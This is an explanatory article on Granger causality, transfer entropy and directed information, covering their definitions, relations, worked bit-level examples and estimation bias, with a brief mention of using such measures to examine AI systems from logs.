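# Directed information and transfer entropy as tools for detecting agency

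## What do these measures set out to detect?

Granger causality, transfer entropy and directed information are statistics computed from recorded time series. Each measures how much the history of one process helps to predict a second process, beyond what the second process's own past predicts. Granger causality, the oldest, comes from 1960s econometrics, transfer entropy from physics, and directed information from communication theory. Neuroscientists use these measures to infer which parts of a brain drive others, and ecologists use them to look for leaders in animal groups and for dependence between species. More recently, some researchers have proposed that the information passing between a system and its surroundings could help define agency, the capacity of a system to act on the world in pursuit of a goal.

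### A thermostat and a room

A heated room is a simple example that raises most of the difficulties. A thermostat senses the air temperature, compares it with a set value, and turns the heater up when the air is too cold and down when it is too warm. The heater changes the air temperature, which the thermostat then senses again. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output affects its own later input. The thermostat is also a controller, a system that acts to hold some variable near a target value despite disturbances. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, adds that a controller draws on a source of energy to do this, so a nail that merely stops something from moving is not a controller. Kennaway describes any such loop with four quantities: the perception (here the sensed temperature), the reference (the set value), the output (the heating) and the disturbance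 (everything else that affects the temperature, such as weather, open windows and guests).

Suppose an observer has a room's temperature and its heater's output for every minute of a winter, but does not know how the two are connected. Each affects the other, but correlation is a poor way to detect this. Kennaway simulated an idealised controller whose output changes at a rate proportional to the gap between reference and perception, and let a slowly varying random disturbance act on it for 1,000 simulated seconds. The correlation between output and perception was 0.002, although each acts directly on the other. The correlation between output and disturbance was −0.999, although the disturbance reaches the controller only through the perception. The correlation between disturbance and perception was 0.043, too small to distinguish from zero. An observer who trusted these figures would conclude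 that the heater and the room do not affect each other and, given weather records as well, that the heater responds directly to the weather. The pattern follows from good control. The output cancels the disturbance, so the perception hardly moves, and the little movement that remains is almost uncorrelated with either the output or the disturbance.

The time order of the readings gives the observer more information. In Kennaway's model, when the reference is constant, the present temperature determines how fast the output is changing, so an observer who samples fast enough could find a dependence that the correlation coefficient misses. Slow sampling can remove such a dependence from the data. Kennaway's example is a capacitor with a randomly varying voltage across it, where the voltage causes the current. When the readings are further apart than the time over which the voltage resembles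 its own past, every measure of shared information between the voltage and current series tends towards zero.

A record of a third variable can also help. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), a classroom exercise, models a house whose indoor temperature equals the outdoor temperature minus the cooling supplied, plus a random fluctuation. Each morning the owner sets the cooling from an imperfect reading of the outdoor temperature. If the owner has calibrated the system correctly, the average indoor temperature does not change with the outdoor temperature. Yet a regression of indoor temperature on both outdoor temperature and cooling recovers their equal and opposite effects, because the owner's small errors make the cooling vary a little independently of the outdoor temperature. With perfect control, the cooling would match changes in the outdoor temperature exactly, and no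 regression could separate their effects.

### Entropy and mutual information in bits

Transfer entropy and directed information replace correlation with quantities from information theory. The basic one is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. If X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

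Now let someone toss a fair coin, X, and send the result over an unreliable line that reports the wrong face one time in ten. Call the report Y. Before the report arrives, the receiver's uncertainty about the toss is 1 bit. Afterwards the receiver can be 90 per cent sure of the toss, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain; this remainder is the conditional entropy H(X|Y). The difference is the mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about the other:

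I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) ≈ 0.53 bits.

Mutual information stays the same when X and Y are exchanged. The toss gives as much information about the report as the report gives about the toss, so mutual information cannot by itself show which of the two acts on the other.

Conditional mutual information is the mutual information between two variables when the observer already knows a third:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

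Suppose a second line, with the same error rate and independent errors, carries its own report, Z, of the same toss. The two reports agree 82 per cent of the time and share about 0.32 bits, although neither affects the other. Given the toss, the reports share no information, so I(Y;Z|X) = 0. The toss is a common driver, a third process that influences two others and so makes one appear to influence the other. Conditioning on the common driver removes this false appearance, but it requires a record of the driver.

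Conditioning can also reveal a dependence that was hidden before. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, give a case that amounts to a line that reports the wrong face of a coin half the time. The mutual information between toss and report averages over these errors and is exactly zero. Yet the toss affects the report every time, because changing the toss while holding the line's error fixed always changes the report. An observer who knew when the errors occurred could work out every toss from the report, gaining a full bit each time.

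Taking time into account introduces direction. Suppose the line also has a delay, so that each report in a long series concerns the previous toss. Past tosses then give 0.53 bits of information about the next report, and past reports add nothing to that. But past reports give no information about the next toss. Transfer entropy and directed information both measure this kind of asymmetry. Their formulas differ mainly in how much of the source's history they include and whether they count its present value.

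### Prediction as a sign of cause

The idea that a cause should improve the prediction of its effect is older than either of those formulas. Granger arrived at his concept of causality after studying a paper by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, according to *Clive Granger*, a memoir of the econometrician by Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013). Granger (1969) turned the idea into a definition in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*. Under this definition, a series Y causes another series X if X can be forecast with a smaller error variance using all the information in the universe up to the present than using the same information without Y's history. If X also causes Y, there is feedback between them.

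Granger's definition requires all the information in the universe, which he called its "one completely unreal aspect". The workable version uses a chosen set of series and, usually, linear forecasts, so causality becomes relative to that set. Granger showed that if an unrecorded series affects Y at once and X one step later, Y improves the forecast of X and so counts as its cause, even though the real cause is the unrecorded series. His remedy was to widen the set. But investigators never examine every possible variable, and as Hendry and Teräsvirta point out, adding more variables can reverse a conclusion about what Granger-causes what. They also offer "predictability" as another name for the concept, and it is the more accurate one.

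If the past of a series already predicts it without error, nothing else can improve the forecast. Granger accepted that, under this definition, such a series can have no cause except its own past. For example, if a heater runs on a fixed daily timetable in a house where the weather never changes, the indoor temperature repeats exactly from day to day. The heater therefore does not count as a cause of the temperature, although the house would be cold without it.

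Transfer entropy keeps Wiener's idea but measures a reduction in uncertainty, whereas Granger causality measures a reduction in forecasting error. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2009) describes this as the difference between "disambiguates" (transfer entropy) and "predicts" (Granger causality).

### Prediction, causal influence and goal pursuit

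People who use these measures often treat three different questions about a pair of processes, X and Y, as one. The questions are whether knowing X helps to predict Y (prediction), whether changing X would change Y (causal influence), and whether X acts on Y for the sake of some outcome (goal pursuit). *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) separated prediction from causal influence in similar terms, and criticised other researchers for using a single measure for both. Granger causality, transfer entropy and directed information directly measure whether X helps to predict Y. It is much less clear how much they reveal about causal influence and goal pursuit.

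Causal influence is defined by intervention, which means setting a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. An experimenter could disconnect the thermostat and switch the heater on or off by the toss of a coin. Any systematic difference in the later temperature between heads and tails must then come from the heater, because nothing else in the house depends on the coin. Lizier and Prokopenko argue that without intervention, transfer entropy measures only observed correlation, even if it looks directional. Barnett and colleagues likewise hold that only perturbing a system can unambiguously identify its physical causal structure.

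*Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) compares transfer entropy, a passive measure, with intervention on two model systems. In one, transfer entropy gives qualitatively the same answer as the intervention. In the other, it shows much the same one-way pattern, but intervening on X affects Y only over much shorter times than the transfer entropy suggests. Over longer times, a hidden third variable drives both. The study concludes that one-way information transfer is necessary but not sufficient for a causal link. The claim of necessity applies to the class of systems studied, and Granger's perfectly regular series shows that it does not hold everywhere.

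Specialists have not settled how serious this gap is. *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021), a statistician's notebook on the two measures, expresses doubt that either formalises causality compellingly, since both seem to ignore confounding, the distortion a common driver produces. It also notes that a paper by Maxim Raginsky, which connects directed information with the mathematics of intervention, has weakened that doubt.

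Controllers complicate even intervention. Kennaway imagines a candle placed beside a thermostat. The candle warms the thermostat's surroundings only briefly, because the heater cuts back, and the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who did not know about the thermostat might infer that the furnace contains a candle detector. An experimenter who tries to force a controlled temperature to a chosen value must either overpower the controller, putting it in a state that may reveal little about its normal operation, or let it cancel the change, which makes the intervention just another disturbance. The second outcome is still informative, because if a disturbance should move a variable but doesn't, something is probably holding the variable in place. Kennaway describes an established test for hidden controllers that works on this principle.

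Information flow alone does not show that a system pursues a goal, because a useless or harmful device can have as much of it as a working regulator. If a thermostat's wiring is reversed so that it heats a warm room and lets a cold one cool, the sensor passes as many bits to the heater as before and the heater acts on the air just as strongly, but the temperature moves away from the set value. For a simple task with a binary sensor and a binary response, LuValle and colleagues constructed controllers with identical information profiles and opposite results. They also proved that success at the task requires some causal information to reach the response, provided that the challenges are unpredictable and call for different responses, and that no other causal route leads to the output.

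A goal-directed subsystem is a part of a larger system whose behaviour is well explained as steering towards some outcome. A thermostat in a house fits this description, though much depends on what counts as a good explanation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, measured by how well the hypothesis that a variable is optimising some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) predicts its behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that such a measure is not objective, because it reflects the fit between a model and a system. *Discovering Agents* (2022) denies that an installed thermostat is an agent, because it would not adapt if someone changed what the heater does, but counts the thermostat together with its design process as one, because designers who knew of the change would have built it differently.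 *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) claims only that an information measure can mark out where agency might arise.

The dispute matters in practice to people who examine AI systems, since goal-directedness is, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* notes, a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI. An outside examiner may have logs of a system's inputs and actions, but no access to its internals and no authority to alter it while customers depend on it. Where several companies' systems interact, there may be no single party able to intervene on all of them. Neuroscientists adopted the Wiener–Granger approach for a similar reason, because the older ways of finding out how one part of a nervous system affects another were to stimulate tissue or destroy it. A test that needed only recorded behaviour would let an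 examiner look for feedback loops and hidden influence in existing data. The case for such a test is weaker inside a trained network, where developers can set any internal value and observe the effect, though they still have to choose which of a very large number of values to try.

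## How are Granger causality, transfer entropy and directed information defined?

The inventors of these three measures were working on different problems. Granger wanted to know which economic series help to forecast others. Hans Marko wanted to describe a conversation, and James Massey wanted to find how much information a channel can carry when the sender sees what arrives. Thomas Schreiber wanted to measure the coupling between physical systems. The formulas are still closely related, and under some conditions they give the same answer.

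In the formulas below, X is the source, the series whose influence we want to measure, and Y is the target. Xₜ is the value of X at step t, and Xᵗ is the list of X's values from the first step through step t.

### Granger's two forecasts

The workable version of Granger's 1969 definition compares two linear forecasts of the target. The restricted forecast uses only the target's own past. The full forecast adds the past of the source:

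Yₜ = Σⱼ aⱼYₜ₋ⱼ + Σⱼ bⱼXₜ₋ⱼ + εₜ.

Here j is the number of steps back in time, up to some maximum lag. The weights aⱼ and bⱼ minimize the forecasting error, and εₜ is the error that remains. X Granger-causes Y if any bⱼ differs from zero. A second equation, with X and Y exchanged, tests for influence in the other direction.

The econometrician John Geweke later supplied the usual measure of strength, the natural logarithm of a ratio of error variances:

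F(X→Y) = ln [ error variance of the restricted forecast / error variance of the full forecast ].

If the source's past does not reduce the error variance, the ratio is 1 and F is zero. If it halves the variance, F is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Because this test depends only on the size of forecasting errors, Granger thought "causality in mean" might be a better name for what it detects. If X determines how widely Y swings but not whether it swings up or down, knowing X doesn't improve the forecast of Y's value, so F is zero even though X affects Y.

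Granger also defined instantaneous causality, in which the present value of one series helps predict the present value of the other. He suspected it often comes from infrequent recording. If X affects Y one day later but the readings are two days apart, the influence can look simultaneous. Infrequent recording can also make a one-way mechanism look like feedback.

### Marko's account of a conversation

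Shannon's theory of communication mostly concerns a sender and a receiver. From the 1960s, Marko extended it to two parties who both send and receive, intending to apply it to human interaction. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern measure back to this work, which appeared in English in 1973.

Marko's theory treats each party as a random process and divides its behaviour into two parts. The total information of Y is the average uncertainty about Y's next value for an observer who knows Y's past. The free information of Y is the uncertainty that remains when the observer knows the past of X as well. The difference between them is the directed transinformation from X to Y:

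T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ|Yᵗ⁻¹) − H(Yₜ|Yᵗ⁻¹, Xᵗ⁻¹) = I(Xᵗ⁻¹; Yₜ | Yᵗ⁻¹),

in the limit of a very long past.

Two machines, X and Y, that copy each other imperfectly illustrate these quantities. At each step, Y copies X's previous bit with a 10 per cent chance of error, and X copies Y's previous bit with a 20 per cent chance of error. All errors are independent, and each machine shows 0 and 1 equally often.

An observer who knows both records predicts Y's next bit from X's last one and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The remaining uncertainty, 0.469 bits, is Y's free information. An observer who has only Y's record must look two steps back, because Y's bits return to Y through X. The returning bit is correct if neither machine made an error, or if both did, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The prediction is therefore wrong 26 per cent of the time, and nothing else in Y's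 record improves it. The remaining uncertainty, 0.827 bits, is Y's total information. The transinformation from X to Y is the difference, 0.827 − 0.469 = 0.358 bits per step.

In the other direction, X's own past also leaves 0.827 bits of uncertainty about its next bit, since a bit copied from X to Y and back is subject to the same two copying errors. Knowing Y's last bit reduces this only to 0.722 bits, because X copies less accurately than Y. The transinformation from Y to X is the difference, 0.105 bits per step.

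An early application of the theory, Mayer's *Gruppenverhalten von Totenkopfaffen unter besonderer Berücksichtigung der Kommunikationstheorie* (1971), analysed dominance between squirrel monkeys. Their behaviour came close to a process in which each act depends on the previous four, and two typical strategies appeared as dominance passed from one animal to the other. Marko called two such patterns "dictator" and "hero". As Tsur and colleagues describe them, a dictator has more free information than its partner and sends more transinformation than it receives. In the hero pattern, the two animals have about equal free information, but one influences the other more than it is influenced.

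### Massey's correction for feedback

In communication theory, a channel is anything that takes an input and returns an output, possibly with errors. Its capacity is the largest number of bits per use that it can carry reliably. If a channel has no memory, its capacity equals the maximum mutual information between input and output over all input distributions. Shannon proved that feedback, which lets the sender see what the receiver got, does not increase the capacity of such a channel.

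When a channel has feedback, mutual information can overstate how much information passes from sender to receiver. Permuter, Weissman and Goldsmith give a simple example in *Finite State Channels with Time-Invariant Deterministic Feedback*. A binary channel flips each bit with probability 1/2, so its output is random whatever is sent, and its capacity is zero. Suppose the sender transmits, at every step, the bit that the receiver got one step earlier. The input series is then a delayed copy of the output series, and over n steps the mutual information between them is n − 1 bits, or nearly 1 bit per step. All of it comes from the feedback path, since the channel carries no information from sender to receiver.

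The excess becomes visible when mutual information is written as a sum over time:

I(Xⁿ; Yⁿ) = Σₜ I(Xⁿ; Yₜ | Yᵗ⁻¹), with t running from 1 to n.

Each term measures how much information the entire input series, including later inputs, gives about the present output. Later inputs can add to the information from earlier ones only when there is feedback, because a later input may then be a response to the present output and so carry information about it without having affected it.

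Massey's 1990 paper, *Causality, Feedback and Directed Information*, replaces the entire input series with the inputs so far:

I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) = Σₜ I(Xᵗ; Yₜ | Yᵗ⁻¹).

This sum is the directed information from X to Y. It is correctly zero for the useless line, because the inputs so far are copies of earlier outputs. The formula already conditions on those outputs, so the inputs add no information about the next one. Some later work on agency generalises the sum to chosen stretches of each series.

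Massey proved that no method of communicating over a channel with feedback can carry more bits per step than the largest achievable directed information per step. Permuter and colleagues showed that codes can reach this limit for a broad class of channels, those with a finite number of internal states in which the inputs do not affect how the states change and the effect of the starting state fades. For these channels, the largest achievable directed information per step is exactly the highest rate at which messages can get through.

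### The conservation law

Massey's correction removes something from the mutual information, and what it removes is itself a directed information. The conservation law, which Massey published with his son Peter in 2005, is

I(Xⁿ; Yⁿ) = I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) + I(Yⁿ⁻¹→Xⁿ).

The last term is the delayed directed information from Y to X, Σₜ I(Yᵗ⁻¹; Xₜ | Xᵗ⁻¹). It uses only values of Y from before step t.

The proof takes a few lines. The probability of any pair of series is a product of one-step probabilities, in which X moves first at each step and Y second:

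p(xⁿ, yⁿ) = Πₜ p(xₜ | xᵗ⁻¹, yᵗ⁻¹) · p(yₜ | xᵗ, yᵗ⁻¹).

The separate probabilities of the two series factorise in the same way, with p(xⁿ) = Πₜ p(xₜ | xᵗ⁻¹) and p(yⁿ) = Πₜ p(yₜ | yᵗ⁻¹). Mutual information is the average logarithm of p(xⁿ, yⁿ) divided by p(xⁿ)p(yⁿ). Substituting the products and pairing the factors for X with each other, and likewise those for Y, turns this logarithm into two sums:

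Σₜ log [ p(yₜ | xᵗ, yᵗ⁻¹) / p(yₜ | yᵗ⁻¹) ] + Σₜ log [ p(xₜ | xᵗ⁻¹, yᵗ⁻¹) / p(xₜ | xᵗ⁻¹) ].

The average of the sum on the left is the directed information from X to Y, and the average of the sum on the right is the delayed directed information from Y to X.

Neither term can be negative, so directed information never exceeds mutual information. The two are equal only if there is "no feedback", meaning here that the past of Y adds nothing to the prediction of X beyond X's own past. For the copying machines, the law gives a mutual information rate of 0.358 + 0.105 = 0.463 bits per step.

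Without the delay on one side, both directed informations would include the other series' present value, and their sum would count any simultaneous dependence twice. *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes* (Amblard and Michel, 2009) calls this dependence the instantaneous information exchange. At each step it equals I(Xₜ; Yₜ | Xᵗ⁻¹, Yᵗ⁻¹), the information that the two present values share once both pasts are known. Mutual information is therefore also the sum of a delayed flow in each direction and an instantaneous exchange that has no direction.

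The law divides the shared information only by time order. Tsur and colleagues illustrate this with a series X of fair coin tosses and a series Y in which each value is X's next toss. Over n steps, the directed information from X to Y is zero, and the n − 1 shared bits all count as flow from Y to X. The result is the same whether Y determines the tosses or copies them from a list made in advance.

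### Kramer's causal conditioning

Gerhard Kramer's 1998 doctoral thesis introduced a notation that makes the relation between mutual and directed information easier to see. Ordinary conditioning on a series uses all of it. Causal conditioning, written with a double bar, uses only what has happened so far:

p(yⁿ||xⁿ) = Πₜ p(yₜ | yᵗ⁻¹, xᵗ), and H(Yⁿ||Xⁿ) = Σₜ H(Yₜ | Yᵗ⁻¹, Xᵗ).

Mutual information is H(Yⁿ) − H(Yⁿ|Xⁿ), and directed information is H(Yⁿ) − H(Yⁿ||Xⁿ). Only the bar changes.

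In this notation, the product used in the proof above becomes p(xⁿ, yⁿ) = p(xⁿ||yⁿ⁻¹) · p(yⁿ||xⁿ). Amblard and Michel call p(xⁿ||yⁿ⁻¹) the feedback factor and p(yⁿ||xⁿ) the feedforward factor. If X is a heater's output and Y is a room's temperature, the feedforward factor describes how the room responds to heat and the feedback factor describes how the thermostat responds to the room. This separation also allows Raginsky to link directed information to intervention.

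Causal conditioning extends to a third series, Z, such as the weather outside the house:

I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ||Zⁿ) = Σₜ I(Xᵗ; Yₜ | Yᵗ⁻¹, Zᵗ).

This is the directed information from X to Y, conditioned at each time step on the values of Z observed so far. It is the natural measure to use when Z may drive both X and Y. Conditioning on the whole of Z would include later values, which may be effects of X or Y.

### What a bit of directed information is worth

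Outside communication, directed information measures how much tips can help a gambler. In 1956 John Kelly showed that a gambler with tips on a series of independent races can increase the growth rate of a fortune by exactly the mutual information between the tips and the winners. *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (Permuter, Kim and Weissman, 2011) extended the result to races that depend on earlier ones and tips that arrive one at a time, with directed information in place of mutual information.

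The gambler bets the entire fortune on every race, dividing it among the horses. The best strategy is to bet on each horse in proportion to its probability of winning, given all past winners and all tips so far, including the one for the current race. A growth rate of 1 bit per race means that the fortune typically doubles each race. The tips raise the growth rate by the directed information from tips to winners, divided by the number of races. When investing in shares, where a losing choice does not usually wipe out the stake, the same quantity is an upper limit on the increase in growth rate.

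One of their examples has two horses. The winner changes from one race to the next 20 per cent of the time, and the tip before each race names the wrong horse 10 per cent of the time. Their result gives a gain of 0.358 bits per race, which means the tips multiply the gambler's fortune by an extra factor of about 1.28 each time. (The figure is the same as for the copying machines because the two error rates are the same.) If the gambler could also see tips for races far in the future, the gain would rise to the mutual information per race, because winners tend to repeat and a tip about tomorrow's winner is therefore useful today. Mutual information is the value of having the whole series of tips in advance, while directed information is the value of receiving them in time order.

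Permuter and colleagues also connected directed information with detection. In their setting, a tester must choose between two fully specified models, one in which X influences Y and one in which it does not. If the tester keeps the risk of missing a real influence below a fixed level, the smallest possible risk of reporting an influence that does not exist falls exponentially with the length of the record, at a rate set by the directed information per step. Real investigators do not start with two fully specified models, and estimating the measures from samples brings further difficulties.

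### Schreiber's transfer entropy

Schreiber's *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) approached the subject from physics. The aim was to quantify the dependence between two systems that evolve together, without assuming that the relation between them is linear. Schreiber started from a model in which the target's next value depends only on its own last l values, and measured how far the data depart from it when the last k values of the source are added:

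T(X→Y) = I(Xₜ₋ₖ, …, Xₜ₋₁; Yₜ | Yₜ₋ₗ, …, Yₜ₋₁).

Written out as an average, the same quantity is

T(X→Y) = E log₂ [ p(yₜ | last l values of Y, last k values of X) / p(yₜ | last l values of Y) ],

where E stands for the average over all the values that X and Y take. The ratio is greater than 1 when the source's past made the value that actually occurred more probable. The name is slightly misleading, since, as *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* points out, the quantity is an information and not an entropy.

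As the history lengths k and l both grow without limit, transfer entropy becomes Marko's directed transinformation. With short histories, the two quantities can be very different. The table gives the transfer entropies for the copying machines.

| History of each series | X to Y | Y to X | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.531 bits | 0.278 bits | 0.809 bits |
| Two steps or more | 0.358 bits | 0.105 bits | 0.463 bits |

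The one-step values are too high because a bit that leaves Y takes two steps to come back, so Y's last bit gives no information about its next bit. Given only Y's last bit, the uncertainty about the next is 1 bit, and X's last bit reduces it to 0.469. Given Y's last two bits, the uncertainty starts at 0.827 bits. The one-step calculation counts the difference of 0.173 bits as transfer from X, even though Y's own past already provides that information. The one-step value from Y to X is too high by the same amount. The sum of the two one-step values exceeds the mutual information rate of 0.463 bits, so they cannot be a division of the information that the two machines share.

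In this example, the usual advice to make the history as long as the memory of the process has to be applied to Y's own record as well as to the joint process. *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* states that transfer entropy agrees with Marko's quantity if the process is a Markov chain of order l or less, meaning that its next state depends only on its last l states. The copying machines together are a Markov chain of order one, because their present bits fix the probabilities of their next bits. With l = 1, however, the two quantities differ, because Y's own record, without X, has a memory of two steps. In other systems the target's record may have an unlimited memory even though the joint process has a short one. Tsur and colleagues report this as a source of bias in estimates of directed information, which often assume that the target alone has a finite memory.

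Too short a history of the source has the opposite effect: it can hide a real influence. If X is a series of coin tosses and Y copies each one three steps later, a transfer entropy that uses only X's last value is zero.

### Differences between transfer entropy and directed information

Directed information is a total, while transfer entropy is a rate. Over n steps, the directed information from X to Y between the copying machines is about 0.358n bits, so it grows with the length of the record even if the machines stay the same. Dividing by n gives the directed information rate, which can be compared across records of different lengths. Transfer entropy describes a single step, and Amblard and Michel observe that using one value for a whole record assumes stationarity, meaning that the statistics of the process do not change over time. Massey's sum does not require stationarity, because each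 of its terms can be different.

Directed information uses a history that grows with every step, whereas transfer entropy uses a window of fixed length. A fixed window makes estimation much easier, but it also causes the errors just described.

Directed information also includes the source's present value, Xₜ, and transfer entropy stops at Xₜ₋₁. With full histories, each term of Massey's sum is a transfer entropy plus the instantaneous information exchange:

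I(Xᵗ; Yₜ | Yᵗ⁻¹) = I(Xᵗ⁻¹; Yₜ | Yᵗ⁻¹) + I(Xₜ; Yₜ | Xᵗ⁻¹, Yᵗ⁻¹).

The copying machines have no instantaneous exchange, because each uses only the other's previous bit. The two-horse example has only instantaneous exchange. Old tips don't help a gambler who already knows the old winners, so the transfer entropy from tips to winners is zero, while the directed information is 0.358 bits per race.

Whether to count the present value of X depends on the order of events within a step. Massey had in mind a channel whose output follows its input at once and whose feedback arrives a step later. Derpich, Silva and Østergaard (2013), in *Fundamental Inequalities and Identities Involving Mutual and Directed Informations in Closed-Loop Systems*, consider the reverse case, where the forward path is delayed and the feedback is immediate. If the feedback is also perfect, Xₜ is a copy of Yₜ, and Massey's formula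 counts the whole entropy of Y as flow from X. Their modified definition uses only those values of X that are old enough to have reached Y, so an investigator has to know the delay to apply it. Someone with minute-by-minute readings from a thermostat that reacts within seconds may not know whether the heater or the temperature changed first.

Faster recording reduces this ambiguity. In *Directed Information, Causal Estimation, and Communication in Continuous Time*, Weissman, Kim and Permuter (2011) proved that cutting a continuous record into finer steps never increases its directed information. In a coarse step, X's present value can include reactions to what Y did earlier in the same step, and a finer division removes some of these reactions. They therefore define the continuous-time value as the greatest lower bound over all divisions. They also note that directed information, unlike mutual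 information, can change when someone recodes a series reversibly. For example, storing each value one step later loses nothing from a long record except at its end, but it changes what an observer knows at each moment.

### When Granger causality and transfer entropy agree

For Gaussian data, in which all the variables jointly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, Granger's statistic and transfer entropy carry the same information. The entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance, σ². In nats, the unit that results from natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), it is ½ ln(2πeσ²). The best forecast of a Gaussian series is also linear, so the uncertainty that remains after the forecast depends only on the variance of the error. Transfer entropy is the difference between two such uncertainties, and the constant terms cancel:

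T(X→Y) = ½ ln [ error variance of the restricted forecast / error variance of the full forecast ] = ½ F(X→Y).

Barnett and colleagues proved this relation in 2009. The Granger statistic is exactly twice the transfer entropy in nats, provided both use the same histories. If adding the source's past halves the error variance, F is 0.693 and the transfer entropy is 0.347 nats, or half a bit. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) uses the same relation with a single step of history. When the source or target consists of several series, the determinant of the error covariance matrix replaces the single variance (*Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, 2010). Amblard and Michel extended the correspondence to simultaneous dependence, for which Geweke had defined a separate measure.

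For Gaussian data, replacing linear regression with a nonlinear method therefore gains nothing, because there is no nonlinear dependence to find. With other data, a non-zero Granger statistic still implies a non-zero transfer entropy, but transfer entropy can be positive when the Granger statistic is zero, as happens when X affects only the variance of Y.

Granger causality and transfer entropy can give different sizes for an influence that both detect. The copying machines produce bits, which are far from Gaussian. If the bits are coded as +1 and −1, the best linear forecast of Y from its own past has an error variance of 0.77, and adding X's last bit reduces this to 0.36. The Granger statistic is therefore 0.76. The Gaussian formula, which halves this statistic and converts it to bits, gives 0.548, while the true transfer entropy is 0.358. From Y to X, the formula gives 0.133 and the true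 value is 0.105. Both measures correctly rank the flow from X to Y as the stronger, but the ratio of the two flows is about 4 by the Gaussian formula and about 3.4 by the true transfer entropies.

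## How are the measures estimated, and when do the estimates mislead?

Transfer entropy and directed information are defined in terms of probabilities, which an investigator has to estimate from the frequencies in a record of two series. In a finite record, these frequencies nearly always show some dependence, even between unrelated series. The investigator gets from the record to a reported value in five steps: choosing how much history to use and at what delay, estimating the measure, correcting the estimate for bias, comparing it with values from data in which the link between the series has been deliberately broken, and adjusting for the number of pairs examined.

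### Choosing the history and the delay

As the copying machines and the delayed coin tosses showed, a history that is too short can inflate the transfer or hide a real influence. Long histories avoid both errors but need far more data, so investigators look for the shortest history that is long enough.

Tsur and colleagues describe one rule for choosing history lengths, from work on the firing of nerve cells. For each pair of lengths, the investigator fits a model, computes its average misfit per step, and adds a penalty of (log n)/2n for each extra step of history, where n is the length of the record. The investigator then chooses the pair with the lowest total. If the chosen length for the source's history is zero, the investigator concludes that the source has no influence.

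The investigator can choose the delay with a similar search, computing the measure at several delays and looking for a peak. In *Universal Estimation of Directed Information*, Jiao, Permuter and colleagues (2012) used estimates of directed information to measure the delays of simulated channels. But the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be high even when there is no influence to detect, so the significance test has to repeat the whole search on every artificial series.

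### Counting and the cost of long histories

When each series takes only a few values, the simplest method is to count how often each combination of target past, source past and next target value occurs, and use these frequencies in the formula in place of the probabilities. Statisticians call the result a plug-in estimate.

Suppose the two series are independent fair coin tosses, and the investigator uses five steps of history from each. Each history has 32 possible patterns, so there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations of the two pasts, and a record of 10,000 samples has only about ten examples of each. Ten fair tosses often give six or seven heads, so in most combinations the source's past seems to shift the odds of the target's next value. These chance shifts do not cancel out, because a shift in either direction counts as information and a plug-in estimate is never negative.

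Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, worked out the average size of this error for unrelated series in which all values are equally likely. If each series has C possible values, and the histories cover l steps of the target and k steps of the source, then N samples give a false transfer of about

Cˡ(Cᵏ − 1)(C − 1) / 2N nats.

The numerator is the number of degrees of freedom, meaning the extra probabilities that the investigator has to estimate after adding the source's past. For two binary series, the formula gives these values:

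| Steps of history in each series | Degrees of freedom | False transfer at 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0001 bits |
| 2 | 12 | 0.0009 bits |
| 3 | 56 | 0.004 bits |
| 4 | 240 | 0.017 bits |
| 5 | 992 | 0.072 bits |

With five steps of history, the false transfer of about 0.07 bits is two-thirds as large as the true transfer of 0.105 bits from Y to X between the copying machines. Reducing it to 0.001 bits would take more than 700,000 samples. Finer measurements also require many samples, since sorting a continuous reading into ten levels gives 810 degrees of freedom with only one step of history. Directed information also includes the source's present value, and Tsur and colleagues' formula gives it 2,016 degrees of freedom for binary series with five past steps.

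The usual remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds (m − 1)/2N nats to each entropy in the calculation, where m is the number of different combinations that occur in the record. This removes most of the average error when every combination occurs often, but corrected values for unrelated series still scatter a little above and below zero.

Kirkley proposes a different correction, based on the number of bits needed to send a message. A sender who uses the source's past to shorten a description of the target must first tell the receiver how the two are related, which also takes bits. Kirkley subtracts these extra bits from the saving and calls the result the reduced transfer entropy. It is negative when the extra bits outnumber the bits saved, so the investigator can treat a positive value as significant without choosing a threshold. In simulations with noisy binary series of 100 steps and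 three-step histories, the standard estimate levelled off at about 35 per cent of its maximum possible value. With 1,000 steps, it still levelled off at about 5 per cent.

### Estimators that assume more

Linear autoregression, the method behind Granger causality, needs much less data because it assumes that each past value contributes in proportion to its size. Five steps of source history add five weights instead of 992 probabilities. Barnett and Bossomaier (2012), in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio*, showed that for a broad class of models the estimated transfer entropy is a rescaled log-likelihood ratio, a standard test statistic. If the true value is zero and the record is long, the estimate in nats multiplied by 2N, where N is the number of samples, follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of extra parameters. With five weights and 10,000 samples, the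 estimate therefore averages only about 0.0004 bits when the true value is zero. The method misses any influence that does not improve a linear forecast.

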